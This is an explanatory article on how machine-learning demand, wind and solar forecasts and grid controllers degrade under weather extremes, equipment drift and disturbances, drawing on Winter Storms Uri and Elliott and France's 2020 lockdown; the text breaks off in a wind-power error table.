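# Robustness of machine-learning forecasts and controllers on the power grid to weather, equipment drift and disturbances

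## What does machine learning do on a power grid, and what can change after training?

An electric power grid is the network of power stations, substations, transformers and lines that carries electricity from producers to consumers. Its operators must constantly calculate how much power people will want tomorrow, how much the wind and sun will supply, which lines will carry the flow, and whether the system would survive a failure. Engineers have long used statistical formulas and physical simulation for this. Increasingly they also use machine learning, in which a program adjusts its internal numbers to fit examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote.

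A machine-learning model applies the relationships it learned from its training data, but conditions on the grid change after training. Winters break records, households buy heat pumps, sensors age, and storms bring down lines. Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in a model's training data and the conditions in which it is used. Robustness is how little the model's performance falls under such a shift.

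### The grid in brief

Grids store little electricity compared with what flows through them, so at every moment generators must produce almost exactly what customers consume. Frequency, the number of cycles that alternating current completes each second, shows how closely the two match. It is normally 60 hertz (Hz) in the United States and 50 Hz in many other places. *Balancing and Frequency Control* (2021), a reference text from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), compares a grid to a water utility in which generators are the pumps, customers draw the water, and frequency is the level in the tanks. When demand exceeds supply, frequency drops across the whole network.

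The most common cause of a sharp drop in frequency is the sudden loss of a generator, which NERC describes as a daily occurrence. For roughly the first dozen seconds, the heavy rotating machines still on the system slow the fall by giving up some of their kinetic energy. Governors, devices that work like a car's cruise control, meanwhile raise the output of other generators and halt the decline within about a minute. Signals from the control room bring frequency back to normal over the next one to ten minutes, and operators then rebuild their reserves. If frequency falls too far, relays disconnect blocks of customers within seconds to keep power on for the rest. Solar panels and batteries connect through electronic converters and have no spinning mass, although their controls can imitate its effect with varying success.

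Besides balancing supply and demand, a grid has to keep the current in each line and transformer low enough to avoid overheating, and the voltage at each substation within a set band. Electricity spreads over all the available paths rather than along a chosen route. When one line trips (its protection switches it out), its power moves at once to the neighbouring lines, which may overload and trip in turn.

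Operators guard against this with the N-1 criterion: the grid must stay within its limits after the loss of any one element. N-2 means the loss of two. *Commission Regulation (EU) 2017/1485* (2017), the rulebook for transmission operators in the EU, requires each operator to simulate a set of possible failures, called a contingency list, at least once every 15 minutes. A grid can be in an official "alert state" while every meter reads normal, if one failure on the list would push it over a limit and the operator has no sufficient remedy.

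### Four kinds of model

Forecasting models predict demand, or the output of wind and solar plants, from minutes to days ahead. They are trained on historical records, such as metered demand paired with the weather and time of day, or a solar farm's output paired with weather forecasts and satellite images of clouds. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a report by the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which manages the grid for more than 27 million customers, describes two forecasting tools that ERCOT already uses. One predicts how full the system's batteries will be, and the other predicts how much power large flexible loads will use. Both average the results of several simpler models, and ERCOT runs a separate neural network for some extreme weather conditions. If a demand forecast is too high, the operator pays for generation that nobody needs. If it is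 too low, too few plants are running, and the operator has to use reserves, buy expensive power or, at worst, cut customers off.

Surrogates are trained models that approximate a slower physical calculation. The underlying physics is a set of equations, a pair for each bus (a connection point on the network). For active power, the part that does useful work, the equation at bus *k* is

$$P_k = \sum_{m=1}^{N} V_k V_m |Y_{km}| \cos(\varphi_k - \varphi_m - \delta_{km})$$

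Here $P_k$ is generation minus load at bus $k$, and $V$ and $\varphi$ are the size and phase angle of the voltage at each of the $N$ buses. The admittance matrix $Y$ is a table that encodes which lines connect which buses and how easily current passes along them. Each entry has size $|Y_{km}|$ and angle $\delta_{km}$. A second equation of the same form covers reactive power, which sustains voltage. Solving both equations for all buses gives the flow on every line.

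Optimal power flow (OPF) looks for the cheapest generator settings that respect the network's physical limits. The AC version uses the full equations, and the DC version uses a linear approximation. A security-constrained version must also respect the limits after each listed failure, and ERCOT reports that its own takes long enough to restrict what it can study in real time. A machine-learning surrogate is appealing because it needs the slow solver only to produce training examples. In POWER Magazine's *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*, Hendrik Hamann of Brookhaven National Laboratory, in the United States, says large models of this type run some studies up to a thousand times faster. Hamann is describing models he develops, and his claim is about speed, not accuracy.

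An error here produces generator settings that look cheap but overload a line when applied. *Improving Learned AC-OPF Feasibility under Distribution Shift with PF-in-the-Loop Correction* (2026) attributes much of the problem to the lack of a step that uses violations in the resulting flows to revise the model's proposed settings.

Detectors take in measurements and return a label, such as fault or no fault, stable or sliding towards instability. A fault is a short circuit or a broken conductor that takes a piece of equipment out of service. PSRC's *Practical Applications of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, a report from a committee of power-protection engineers, covers two conditions that are hard to detect: high-impedance faults, where a fallen wire draws too little current for ordinary protection to react, and the slow onset of voltage instability. Detectors are trained on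 sensor recordings, drone photographs, sound or thermal images, some of them labelled. Because failures are rare, engineers add simulated faults or train a model only on normal operation and flag departures from it. A missed fault can leave a live wire on the ground, and a false alarm disconnects a healthy line, which is the kind of loss the N-1 criterion is meant to cover.

Controllers choose actions, such as what voltage to set or when to charge a battery. Most learned controllers are trained by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a numerical reward after each step. This training takes place in a simulator because operators won't risk blackouts on a real grid. *Reinforcement Learning for Power-Flow Network Analysis* (2026) lists three obstacles to real use: safety limits, the many trials needed for training, and the need to perform well in rare but critical failures. A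 controller's mistakes affect equipment directly, and a person may have only seconds to step in.

Wilden (2026) reports in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* that utilities use AI to forecast demand and decide which equipment to maintain first, but that inconsistent or unauditable results hold back wider use. One expert told Wilden that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read and done, or why.

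### Covariate shift, concept drift and extrapolation

Write *x* for a model's inputs (temperature, hour, the load at each bus) and *y* for the outcome it should predict. P(x) describes how often each input occurs. P(y|x) describes which outcomes go with a given input, and with what probability. Together they make up the whole situation:

$$P(x, y) = P(y \mid x)\,P(x)$$

Either factor can change, and the average error shows why both matter. If *e(x)* is the model's typical error at input *x*, then

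$$\text{average error} = \int e(x)\,P(x)\,dx$$

Covariate shift is a change in P(x) while P(y|x) stays the same. For example, cold days may become more common while demand responds to weather as before. Suppose a model's error is 1 per cent on mild days and 3 per cent on freezing ones. If the share of freezing days rises from 10 to 40 per cent, its average error rises from 1.2 to 1.8 per cent, even though neither the model nor the customers have changed.

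Concept drift, which many papers call concept shift, is a change in P(y|x), so the same input now has a different correct answer. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), a study of software that tracks what pupils know, calls it perhaps the hardest shift to adapt to, because P(y|x) is what a predictive model tries to estimate. The same reasoning applies to predictive models on the grid.

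Extrapolation is prediction for inputs outside the range of the training data. It is an extreme case of covariate shift, since P(x) was zero there during training, but it is worth naming separately because the data contain no evidence about P(y|x) in that region. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (Chen and Xia, 2026) shows that the usual definition of concept shift fails when training inputs and new inputs cover different ranges. For example, if the training record has no data at −15 °C, it provides no earlier rule at that temperature to compare with a new one.

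### A heating example

In a hypothetical region, demand is 30 gigawatts (GW) on any day at 15 °C or warmer and rises by 0.5 GW for each degree below that. A gigawatt is roughly the output of one large nuclear reactor. A model fitted to records of days down to −5 °C learns this rule exactly, predicting 37.5 GW at 0 °C and 40 GW at −5 °C. If the next winter has twice as many freezing days but none below −5 °C, P(x) has changed but the forecasts are still perfect, because covariate shift does no harm where the model has already learned the correct rule.

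When the temperature falls to −15 °C, the model extends its straight line and forecasts 30 + 0.5 × 30 = 45 GW. But below −5 °C, electric backup heaters switch on across the region, and each further degree of cold adds 1 GW instead of 0.5 GW. Actual demand is 40 + 10 = 50 GW, which leaves the operator 5 GW short. The error comes from extrapolation rather than drift, because the heaters were in people's homes all along.

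The usual test would not have caught this failure. Modellers usually set aside a random part of the record, train on the rest and score the model on the part they kept back. Here every day they kept back would also be above −5 °C, so the model would score well. AI for Climate Action's *Situational Awareness* (2026), a set of lecture slides from a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), illustrates the same problem with coloured dots on a plane. A dividing line that sorts the held-out dots correctly misclassifies every dot from farther along one axis.

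A few years later, in a milder winter, households have replaced gas boilers with heat pumps, and demand rises by 0.6 GW per degree of cold instead of 0.5 GW. A day at 0 °C needs 39 GW, while the model forecasts 37.5 GW. The record contains plenty of days at 0 °C, but demand at that temperature has changed, so this is concept drift. The 1.5 GW error is much smaller than the 5 GW error from the backup heaters, but it returns on every such day and grows by 0.1 GW for each degree colder. Because forecasts are too low day after day, and the shortfall is largest on the coldest days, an attentive operator can notice the pattern and refit the model, whereas the backup heaters give no warning before the first very cold morning.

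The two errors can also compound. If the new heat pumps also rely on backup heaters, and the slope below −5 °C again doubles, from 0.6 to 1.2 GW per °C, demand at −15 °C is 42 + 12 = 54 GW. The old model's forecast is then 9 GW too low, which is more than the 8 GW total of the errors from the heaters alone (5 GW) and the steeper slope alone (3 GW).

### Weather, equipment and disturbances

Weather mainly affects P(x). A cold spell within the range of the record causes only covariate shift, but a more extreme one also forces the model to extrapolate. Changes in equipment and habits mainly affect P(y|x), as with the heat pumps or with ageing solar panels, which yield less power from the same sunshine. The 2020 pandemic, one of the slides' examples, affected demand forecasts in a similar way, because people who stay at home use electricity differently at the same hour and temperature. ERCOT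 expects models to need continuous tuning because the grid keeps evolving.

Sensor changes are harder to classify. *Model-Agnostic Online Certificate-Driven Calibration for Time Series Forecasting Under Distribution Shift* (2026) lists sensor replacement and recalibration under covariate shift, on the grounds that the process generating the data is unchanged. The physical process is unchanged, but the relationship between the model's inputs and the correct forecast can change. Suppose the region's thermometer begins to read 2 °C too high. When it reads 0 °C, the air is really at −2 °C, and demand by the original rule is 38.5 GW, not 37.5 GW. The same input now has a different correct answer, so for the model this is concept drift.

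Disturbances such as a line trip change the grid's topology, meaning which lines, transformers and busbars (the conductors in a substation where lines meet) are connected, and how. When the only line between two buses opens, their shared entry in the admittance matrix *Y* becomes zero, and each bus's own entry shrinks by the line's admittance. The same loads and generator outputs then produce different flows. For a surrogate whose inputs are loads alone, the outage is therefore concept drift. If the topology is also an input, the outage is a covariate shift, or extrapolation if no training case had that line out. The type of shift, and in part the remedy, depend on what the modeller included in *x*.

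A bad winter storm can bring all of these changes in one night. Temperatures fall below the record, ice on the blades reduces what wind turbines produce at a given wind speed, schools and offices close, and falling branches take out lines. The textbook definitions vary one factor and hold the other fixed, but in real events both usually change. Research on these changes is also uneven. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Time Series* (2025), a survey, found that work aimed specifically at concept shift in time series remained limited.

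### Measuring the error

Forecasters most often report the mean absolute percentage error (MAPE). For *n* hours with actual values $y_i$ and forecasts $\hat{y}_i$,

$$\text{MAPE} = \frac{100}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|y_i-\hat{y}_i|}{y_i}$$

In the example, the error at −15 °C is 5 GW out of 50 GW, or 10 per cent. On the 0 °C day with heat pumps, it is 1.5 GW out of 39 GW, or 3.8 per cent. MAPE is easy to read, but it is undefined for solar power at night because it divides by the actual value, which is zero.

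The root mean square error (RMSE) squares each error, averages the squares and takes the root:

$$\text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i-\hat{y}_i)^2}$$

It comes out in gigawatts, and the squaring gives large misses extra weight.

Some forecasts give a range instead of a single number. A 90 per cent prediction interval, say 36.8 to 38.2 GW, should contain the actual value nine times in ten. Coverage is the share of hours in which the actual value falls inside the interval. A forecast is well calibrated when its stated probabilities match the observed frequencies.

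MAPE, RMSE and coverage can all look healthy over a year that contains a disaster. Suppose a model has a MAPE of 1 per cent, an RMSE of 0.44 GW and exactly 90 per cent coverage in ordinary hours, when demand is about 35 GW. On one day of the year, however, the temperature is −15 °C, and for all 24 hours the forecast is 5 GW too low and demand falls outside the prediction interval.

| | Ordinary year | Same year with the cold day | The cold day alone |
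|---|---|---|---|
| MAPE | 1.00% | 1.02% | 10% |
| RMSE | 0.44 GW | 0.51 GW | 5 GW |
| Coverage of the 90% interval | 90.0% | 89.8% | 0% |

The MAPE changes by only 0.02 percentage points. The RMSE changes more, but 0.51 GW would not cause concern. Coverage is the most misleading measure, because a 90 per cent interval can miss in 876 hours a year and still meet its target, so those 24 hours are hard to notice. Scoring each temperature band separately would reveal the problem, provided the test data include temperatures that low.

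MAPE and RMSE also score a demand forecast that is 5 GW too high almost the same as one that is 5 GW too low (exactly the same for RMSE), although the first leads to extra fuel costs and the second can lead to blackouts. Forecasters have special scores that give more weight to hours with extreme events. Engineers also assess controllers on robustness and on resilience, which is how fully and quickly performance recovers after a drop.

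## How do demand forecasts fail when weather or habits leave the record?

Every day, grid operators forecast the next day's demand hour by hour and use the result to decide which power stations should be running. Électricité de France (EDF), the main French supplier, does this with a generalised additive model, a formula that adds up separate effects fitted to past data. Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude (2020), in *Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France*, describe one. In simplified form:

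$$\text{load} = \text{day type} + \beta_{\text{day}} \times \text{load yesterday} + \gamma \times \text{load a week ago} + f(\text{temperature}) + g(\text{time of year}) + \text{trend}$$

The model has 48 copies, one for each half-hour of the day. The coefficient β differs by day of the week because demand normally rises from Sunday to Monday and falls from Friday to Saturday. The model uses both the current temperature and slow moving averages of temperature, since buildings take time to cool or warm. Hong and Lee (2026) report in *Reliable Grid Forecasting* that demand in California follows temperature most closely after a three-hour lag.

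Neural networks use much the same inputs but learn how to combine them. S&P Global's *US energy transition, extreme weather creating power demand forecasting challenges* (2023) reports that New England's grid operator blends neural networks with tree-based models and leaves the final forecast to its staff.

Cold snaps and heatwaves make the temperature term less accurate because *f* has to extrapolate beyond the coldest or hottest days in the record. The term for yesterday's load adds to the error on the first day, since yesterday was mild. Changed habits make the day types and the coefficients on past load less accurate. A storm over a holiday causes both problems. The formula also assumes that a holiday and a hard frost each have their usual effect when they coincide, but the record may contain many cold days and many Christmases without a very cold Christmas to test this.

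### Weather errors and model errors

When a forecast misses, the weather input may have been wrong, or the demand model may have been wrong about what that weather would do. Write $T$ for the actual temperature, $\hat{T}$ for the forecast temperature, $y$ for actual demand and $F$ for the demand model. The total error splits into two parts:

$$y - F(\hat{T}) = \underbrace{[\,y - F(T)\,]}_{\text{model error}} + \underbrace{[\,F(T) - F(\hat{T})\,]}_{\text{weather error}}$$

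An analyst can measure both parts after the event by running the model again with the temperatures that actually occurred.

The weather part grows in the cold even if the weather forecast is no less accurate than usual. Abubakkar, Debnath and Mia (2026), in *Interpretable Physics-Informed Load Forecasting for U.S. Grid Resilience*, use a curve fitted to Texan demand. Below 18.5 °C it is

$$D(T) = 47.2\,T^2 - 1560.6\,T + 51{,}230 \ \text{MW}$$

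which gives 40 GW at 10 °C, 51 GW at 0 °C and 72 GW at −10 °C. Suppose the weather forecast is 3 °C too warm. On this curve the demand forecast is then 1.4 GW too low if the true temperature is 10 °C, 4.3 GW too low at 0 °C and 7.1 GW too low at −10 °C. The same three degrees cost five times as much on the coldest day.

Neither part includes power plant failures. Customers lose power when demand exceeds available generation, so a blackout can occur even with a perfect demand forecast if enough plants fail.

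### Winter Storms Uri and Elliott

Abubakkar and colleagues describe Winter Storm Uri, which struck Texas in February 2021, as a case of "forecasting failure" in which operators scheduled too little reserve for a spike that statistical models had underestimated. The official inquiries put more emphasis on the loss of generation. According to *Inquiry into Bulk-Power System Operations During December 2022 Winter Storm Elliott* (2023), a joint staff report by NERC and FERC, the US federal energy regulator, the investigation of Uri found that this loss had two causes, power stations unprepared for cold and problems with the natural gas supply. At the worst moment, unplanned outages had removed about 65.6 GW of generation across Texas and the south-central states. Operators disconnected more than 20 GW of customer demand, the largest controlled cut in US history. More than 4.5 million people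 in Texas lost power, some for as long as four days, and estimates of the death toll range from over 200 to over 800.

During Uri, meters recorded only the demand that ERCOT managed to serve, so the Texan record shows far less load in the coldest hours than customers wanted. A model trained on those hours will underestimate demand in the next such storm unless the modeller adds the disconnected demand back.

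Most short-term and next-day demand forecasts in the area affected by Winter Storm Elliott in December 2022 were too low at the peak, and the mean percentage error across all forecasts there for 23 and 24 December was just under 10 per cent, according to *Winter Storm Elliott Report Highlights Reliability Impact*, a summary by MRO, one of NERC's regional bodies. PJM, which runs the grid for more than 65 million people in the eastern United States, made an initial forecast several days ahead that was 14 per cent below the actual peak of 23 December, according to E&E News' *Why the U.S. needs a grid that's 'bigger than the weather'*. PJM later called demand that weekend an "extreme outlier" in both size and timing.

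MRO attributes the low forecasts of demand to inaccurate weather forecasts, changes in consumer behaviour, and the lack of any history of extreme cold on a holiday weekend. The first belongs to the weather part of the error, and the other two belong to the model part.

Texas also had a problem with its choice of software. ERCOT did not use its newly upgraded forecasts from the supplier Itron, which included better handling of extreme weather, by one account because it had not had time to test the upgrade thoroughly. Its backup system could draw on only one weather provider, and ERCOT forecaster Calvin Opheim later told colleagues that this led to higher errors than the Itron models would have made, S&P Global reported. With several providers, an operator can average out one provider's mistake or at least notice that the providers disagree.

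Even so, plant failures contributed more to the emergency than forecast errors did. FERC and NERC counted 90.5 GW of generation that failed or ran at reduced output at the same time. Including plants already out of service, 127 GW was unavailable, or 18 per cent of the resources planners had expected in the US part of the eastern grid. Operators in the Southeast cut more than 5.4 GW of demand. Power Magazine noted that nearly 80 per cent of the generators with freezing problems failed at temperatures above their documented minimum. The plants' ratings were therefore wrong, as well as the demand forecasts.

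The two failures may have been partly linked. On 24 December, gas plants totalling 9.9 GW were unavailable for market reasons, such as failing to find a seller in the short-term gas market. Owners buy gas ahead when they expect their plants to run, and a demand forecast that is 10 per cent too low gives some of them less reason to do so. It is unclear how much of the 9.9 GW would have been available with a better forecast.

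Heatwaves also make demand harder to forecast. During the heatwave of 4–12 July 2024, California's grid operator had an average day-ahead error of 4.55 per cent and missed the peak by 3.2 GW, according to a third-party analysis that Hong and Lee cite. A commercial forecast averaged 2.65 per cent error over the same days, so a good part of the operator's error was avoidable.

### The French lockdown

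France's lockdown of March 2020 changed electricity demand even though the weather was not unusual. Obst and colleagues trained their model on data from 2012 to August 2019 and tested it on the months that followed. They used observed temperatures instead of forecast ones, so the errors come entirely from the demand model. The average error was 1.39 per cent before the lockdown and 4.83 per cent in its first month. The forecasts were too high, and experts at EDF had to correct them by hand.

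During the lockdown, weekday demand came to resemble Saturday demand. When the model's coefficients readjusted to the new data, only those on past load moved noticeably. Monday's fell because offices no longer reopened after the weekend, and Saturday's rose because Friday's demand was already low. Part of this pattern may come from the method, which moves coefficients with large inputs first, since loads in the tens of thousands of megawatts are much larger than the other inputs. But the pattern fits the explanation that the lockdown changed the weekly rhythm of demand more than people's response to cold.

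Treating every day as a Saturday, the obvious fix, gave an error of 6.09 per cent in the first month, worse than leaving the model unchanged. But the Saturday forecasts were too low where the others were too high, so they were useful in a weighted average of all the candidate models.

| Model (average percentage error) | 1 Sept 2019 – 15 Mar 2020 | 16 Mar – 15 Apr 2020 | 16 Apr – 7 June 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
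| Original model | 1.39 | 4.83 | 3.12 |
| Kalman filter, no break | 1.26 | 3.66 | 1.89 |
| Kalman filter, break at the lockdown | – | 2.73 | 1.62 |
| Corrections copied from Italy | – | 4.11 | 6.09 |
| Every day treated as a Saturday | 8.33 | 6.09 | 8.40 |
| Weighted average of all models | 1.28 | 2.54 | 1.49 |

### Updating the model as it runs

The Kalman filter in the table is a method for revising a model's coefficients each time a new measurement arrives. Obst and colleagues kept the shape of every effect fixed and put a multiplier in front of each, ten in all. This leaves few numbers to learn, so the model can react after a handful of observations. With $f$ for the list of effects and $\theta$ for the multipliers, the forecast is $\hat{y} = \theta^\top f$. Once the actual demand $y$ is known, the filter updates the multipliers:

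$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta + \frac{P f}{f^\top P f + \sigma^2}\,(y - \hat{y})$$

Here $P$ is the filter's uncertainty about the multipliers and $\sigma^2$ is the ordinary noise in demand. The larger $P$ is, the more of a forecast miss the filter attributes to wrong multipliers rather than noise, and the more it adjusts them. Each observation reduces the uncertainty, so the filter lowers $P$, then adds a quantity $Q$ to allow for further change before the next observation.

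In a made-up case with a single multiplier, the original model expects 50 GW, actual demand is 45 GW and the noise is 1 GW. If the multiplier's variance $P$ is 0.0001, an uncertainty of about 1 per cent, the multiplier falls from 1 to 0.98 and the next forecast on a similar day is 49 GW. If the modeller first adds a $Q$ of 0.01 to $P$, raising the uncertainty to about 10 per cent, the multiplier falls to 0.904 and the next forecast is 45.2 GW.

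In the French test, adding a large $Q$ on the day of the lockdown cut the first month's error from 3.66 to 2.73 per cent, but this relied on knowing the date. When a change is unannounced, somebody has to notice it, or a drift detector (a test for lasting changes in a model's errors) has to supply the date. Keeping $Q$ large all the time would let the filter react quickly to real breaks, but it would also react to every unusual day.

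The filter also adapts slowly, because each of the 48 half-hourly models receives only one new observation a day. On the first two days of lockdown, the filter with the break had an RMSE of 2,674 MW, only 11 per cent below the original model's 3,005 MW. Corrections copied from Italy, which had locked down a week earlier, reduced the RMSE to 1,984 MW. But they were badly wrong in the second month, when Italian demand recovered faster than French demand. A storm like Elliott does most of its damage in two days, so a filter would still be adjusting when the cold lifted, and would then apply the storm's corrections to ordinary weather.

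### Adding synthetic extreme days

The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a non-profit research body in the United States, attributes the forecast errors during Elliott to a lack of historical data for similar cold and load. Its *Load Forecasting Initiative* therefore proposes adding invented examples of such extremes to the training sets of short-term demand models, so that the models can learn from these conditions before they occur. This is a form of data augmentation, which means enlarging a training set with altered copies of real data.

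In the heating example from the previous section, the record stopped at −5 °C and backup heaters switched on below that. To add colder days, the modeller lowers the temperatures of the coldest real days by, say, 10 °C, which produces days at −15 °C, and then assigns each altered day a demand figure. The modeller mixes these days with the real ones, retrains the model and scores it on a real storm left out of the training set.

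The result depends heavily on the demand assigned to each synthetic day. If the modeller extends the known slope, a day at −15 °C gets 45 GW instead of the true 50 GW, and the retrained model repeats the original 5 GW error, now with apparent support from the data. A better figure has to come from outside the record, such as from a colder region with similar heating or a simulation of houses with backup heaters. Adding too many synthetic days can also make the model worse on ordinary ones. The method helps only with conditions that somebody thought to invent, and forecasters in 2019 would have had little reason to generate a spring in which demand on every weekday looked like a Saturday's.

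### Newer models under extreme conditions

Hu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Resilient Load Forecasting under Climate Change*, try to get more out of the few extreme days that a record already holds. They start from a conditional neural process, a network that forecasts a day by consulting a set of past days. The standard version converts each past day into a list of numbers and averages the lists, so a rare cold day disappears among the mild ones. Their version, AdaCNP, scores how closely each past day resembles the day ahead and gives similar days more weight:

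$$w_i = \frac{e^{s_i/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{s_k/\tau}}$$

where $s_i$ is the similarity score of past day $i$. A small $\tau$ concentrates the weight on a few days, and a large one spreads it almost evenly.

The AdaCNP paper claims a mean squared error 22 per cent below the strongest competitor's in extreme periods, but its results table does not support this. On eight years of PJM data, AdaCNP's error is 0.95 against 0.99 for the standard version, which is 4 per cent lower and well within the stated spread of about ±0.1. On data from a North American utility between 1985 and 1992, it is 0.10 against 0.11, or 9 per cent lower, and even the most favourable rounding could not make that gap more than about 17 per cent. The competitors are all close relatives of AdaCNP or simple statistical models, and none is like EDF's formula.

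Hu and colleagues test on extreme days, which they define as days whose load curve differs sharply from those of the seven days before and after. This definition catches sudden changes but may miss the middle of a long cold spell, when the neighbouring days are just as cold. AdaCNP weights past days by their similarity to the coming day, so if the record holds nothing similar, it relies on the closest cold day and extrapolates like any other model.

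Time-series foundation models learn from very large collections of series from many fields, so they can forecast a new series without further training, which researchers call zero-shot use. In theory, a model that has seen thousands of kinds of sudden change should cope better with a new one. The results so far are mixed. *FETS Benchmark* (2026) cites one earlier test in which such models matched purpose-trained ones on household demand, and another in which purpose-trained models consistently forecast electricity prices better in five European markets. *Empirical Assessment of Time-Series Foundation Models For Power System Forecasting Applications* (2026) reports zero-shot errors of 7.7 to over 14 per cent for solar, wind and demand, and judges them far too high for running a grid.

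Missing weather information is one likely reason demand forecasts fail. *Benchmarking Time Series Foundation Models for Load Forecasting Under Covariate Uncertainty* (2026) distinguishes models that use only past demand from those that also use weather and calendar data. A model that uses only past demand cannot anticipate a cold front, because yesterday's demand contains no sign of it. Hong and Lee's results are consistent with this. Chronos, a foundation model they ran without weather data, had the lowest error of all their models one hour ahead, at 2.10 per cent. They give two conflicting figures for its day-ahead error, 7.59 and 5.23 per cent, but both are higher than the 3.68 per cent of their best model with weather data.

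### Similar average errors, different reserves

Larson (2024) argues in *Operational Forecasting Trends and Challenges*, an EPRI presentation, that reducing average error is no longer a sufficient goal. Hong and Lee estimated how much spare generation an operator would need above each forecast to cover 99.5 per cent of hours. Two of their models had almost the same average error on Californian demand, 3.84 and 3.86 per cent, but required reserves of 17.45 and 12.75 per cent. On a forecast of 40 GW, that is 7.0 GW against 5.1 GW.

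Much of this gap comes from bias. The model with the smaller reserve overestimated demand by 508 MW on average, while the other underestimated it by 326 MW. The higher forecast already includes some of the reserve an operator would otherwise add. Versions of the same models with similar bias had much closer reserves, at 13.65 and 14.17 per cent.

A model can need less reserve because it forecasts too much demand, a problem one study calls "fake safety". In that study, training one model to avoid low forecasts cut its reserve from 28.70 to 13.83 per cent, but only by making it forecast 1,862 MW too high on average. Adding a penalty for high forecasts reduced that model's bias to 456 MW at a reserve of 15.18 per cent, but the same penalty raised another model's bias to 2,027 MW. Operators should therefore check bias and reserve together, and repeat the check after any change in training.

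The reserve measure, like the prediction intervals in the previous section, can fail to reflect a disaster. It leaves out 0.5 per cent of hours, or about 44 a year, which is nearly the length of the two worst days of Winter Storm Elliott.

### Rooftop solar and data centres

Rooftop solar changes demand permanently, unlike storms or the drop in French demand, which began to recover within months. This is because operators usually see only what customers draw from the grid, which is their consumption minus what their panels produce. Suppose a region consumes 30 GW at noon and its rooftop panels produce 6 GW under a clear sky and 1 GW under cloud. The grid supplies 24 GW on the clear day and 29 GW on the cloudy one. If the number of panels doubles, the grid supplies 18 GW and 28 GW. Cloud now raises demand by 10 GW instead of 5 at the same temperature and hour, so a model fitted before the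 panels doubled underestimates the effect of cloud. New England's grid operator told S&P Global that rooftop solar had brought "a significant level of variability" to daytime demand.

Telling the model how many panels are installed does not reliably improve its forecasts. California has more than 17 GW of these panels, and Hong and Lee gave one of their models the installed capacity in each utility's territory. Average error and reserve both improved for one large utility, became slightly worse for another, and changed little for the rest. Installed capacity changes over months, so it can't track the clouds that pass within minutes and cause the hardest errors. EPRI tracks the slower change by fitting a separate model for each year from 2000 to 2023 in 75 US grid areas and comparing how demand responded to temperature and sunlight.

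Data centres add demand that the usual inputs barely capture. If a 1 GW site opens in a region whose model has a coefficient of 0.6 on yesterday's load and 0.2 on last week's, the next day's forecast includes 0.6 GW of the new demand. After a week it includes 0.8 GW, and the remaining 0.2 GW is missing until someone refits the model. Forecasters have concentrated on how much data-centre load will arrive over five to ten years, and Markovic (2025), in *Forecasting Data Center Load for Operations*, names hourly forecasts for individual sites as the industry's next focus.

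Long-range demand forecasts are also very uncertain. In *Load Forecasting for a Structurally Uncertain Grid*, Chernyakhovskiy (2026) reports that requests to connect to the Texas grid, taken at face value, imply fourfold growth in its peak demand by 2032, and asks how much energy each site will actually use. A city's demand is smooth because millions of households make separate decisions, but one company can shift hundreds of megawatts within the hour by moving a large computing job, with no change in the weather or the calendar.

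## How do wind and solar forecasts fail in unusual weather?

Operators subtract expected wind and solar output from expected demand, and other power stations must supply the rest. A wind forecast that is 3 GW too high therefore leaves the same gap as a demand forecast that is 3 GW too low. Weather explains part of the hourly change in demand but almost all of the hourly change in wind and solar output, so a mistake about the weather matters even more for wind and solar forecasts.

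### From weather forecast to power forecast

A wind or solar forecast starts with a weather model, which divides the atmosphere into boxes and calculates how the wind, temperature and moisture in each will change. A power model then converts the predicted weather at a site into megawatts. The learned power models in *Graph Neural Networks in Wind Power Forecasting* (2025) predict a wind farm's average output for the hour. Their input is the predicted wind 100 metres above the ground, roughly the height of a turbine's hub, at every point of a map around the farm. For solar plants, the main input is irradiance, the power of the sunlight falling on each square metre. The sun's position is known exactly, so most of the uncertainty comes from clouds and whatever else is in the air or on the panels.

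As with demand, part of the total error comes from the weather forecast and part from the power model. Dehghan, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *An AI-Based Decision-Support Pipeline for Day-Ahead Photovoltaic Forecasting*, estimated the weather part at a British charging station with solar panels. They compared forecasts based on weather data compiled after the event with forecasts based on weather predictions made 24 hours ahead. Using the predictions raised daylight RMSE by 13.1 per cent under one test procedure and by 4.2 per cent under another. A study that uses only after-the-event weather will therefore report smaller errors than an operator would see. Most of the error at this site was present even with the after-the-event data. Such data usually describe a whole grid box, not the sky above one building, and the power model was trained on only a year of records, with 9.25 per cent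 of the hours missing.

A turbine's own recent behaviour adds information that the weather forecast lacks. *Fourier Geometric Wind Power Forecasting with Numerical Weather Prediction* (2026) combines weather forecasts with each turbine's recent output, local wind speed and orientation at three wind farms, and concludes that weather forecasts alone are not enough to predict a single turbine's output. Including them did improve the power predictions at all three farms, with larger gains at longer horizons. Recent readings are therefore most useful for the next few hours, and a day-ahead forecast depends mainly on the weather model.

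### How the power curve enlarges wind errors

The power a turbine can take from the wind rises with the cube of the wind speed:

$$P = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\rho\,A\,C_p\,v^3$$

Here $v$ is the wind speed, $A$ the area the blades sweep, $\rho$ the density of the air and $C_p$ the share of the wind's power that the turbine captures. The cube law holds only in the middle of a turbine's range of wind speeds. A typical turbine starts to generate at about 3 metres per second (m/s), reaches its maximum output at about 12 m/s, and holds that level in stronger wind by turning its blades. At about 25 m/s it shuts down to prevent damage. The graph of output against wind speed is the turbine's power curve.

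Consider a hypothetical farm of 100 such turbines with a maximum output of 3 megawatts (MW) each.

| Forecast wind | Actual wind | Forecast output | Actual output | Forecast error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 m/s | 9 m/s | 89 MW | 127 MW | 38 MW too low |
| 8 m/s | 7 m/s | 89 MW | 60 MW | 29 MW too high |
| 14 m/s | 18 m/s | 300 MW | 300 MW | none |
| 24 m/s | 26 m/s | 300 MW | 0 MW | 300 MW too high |

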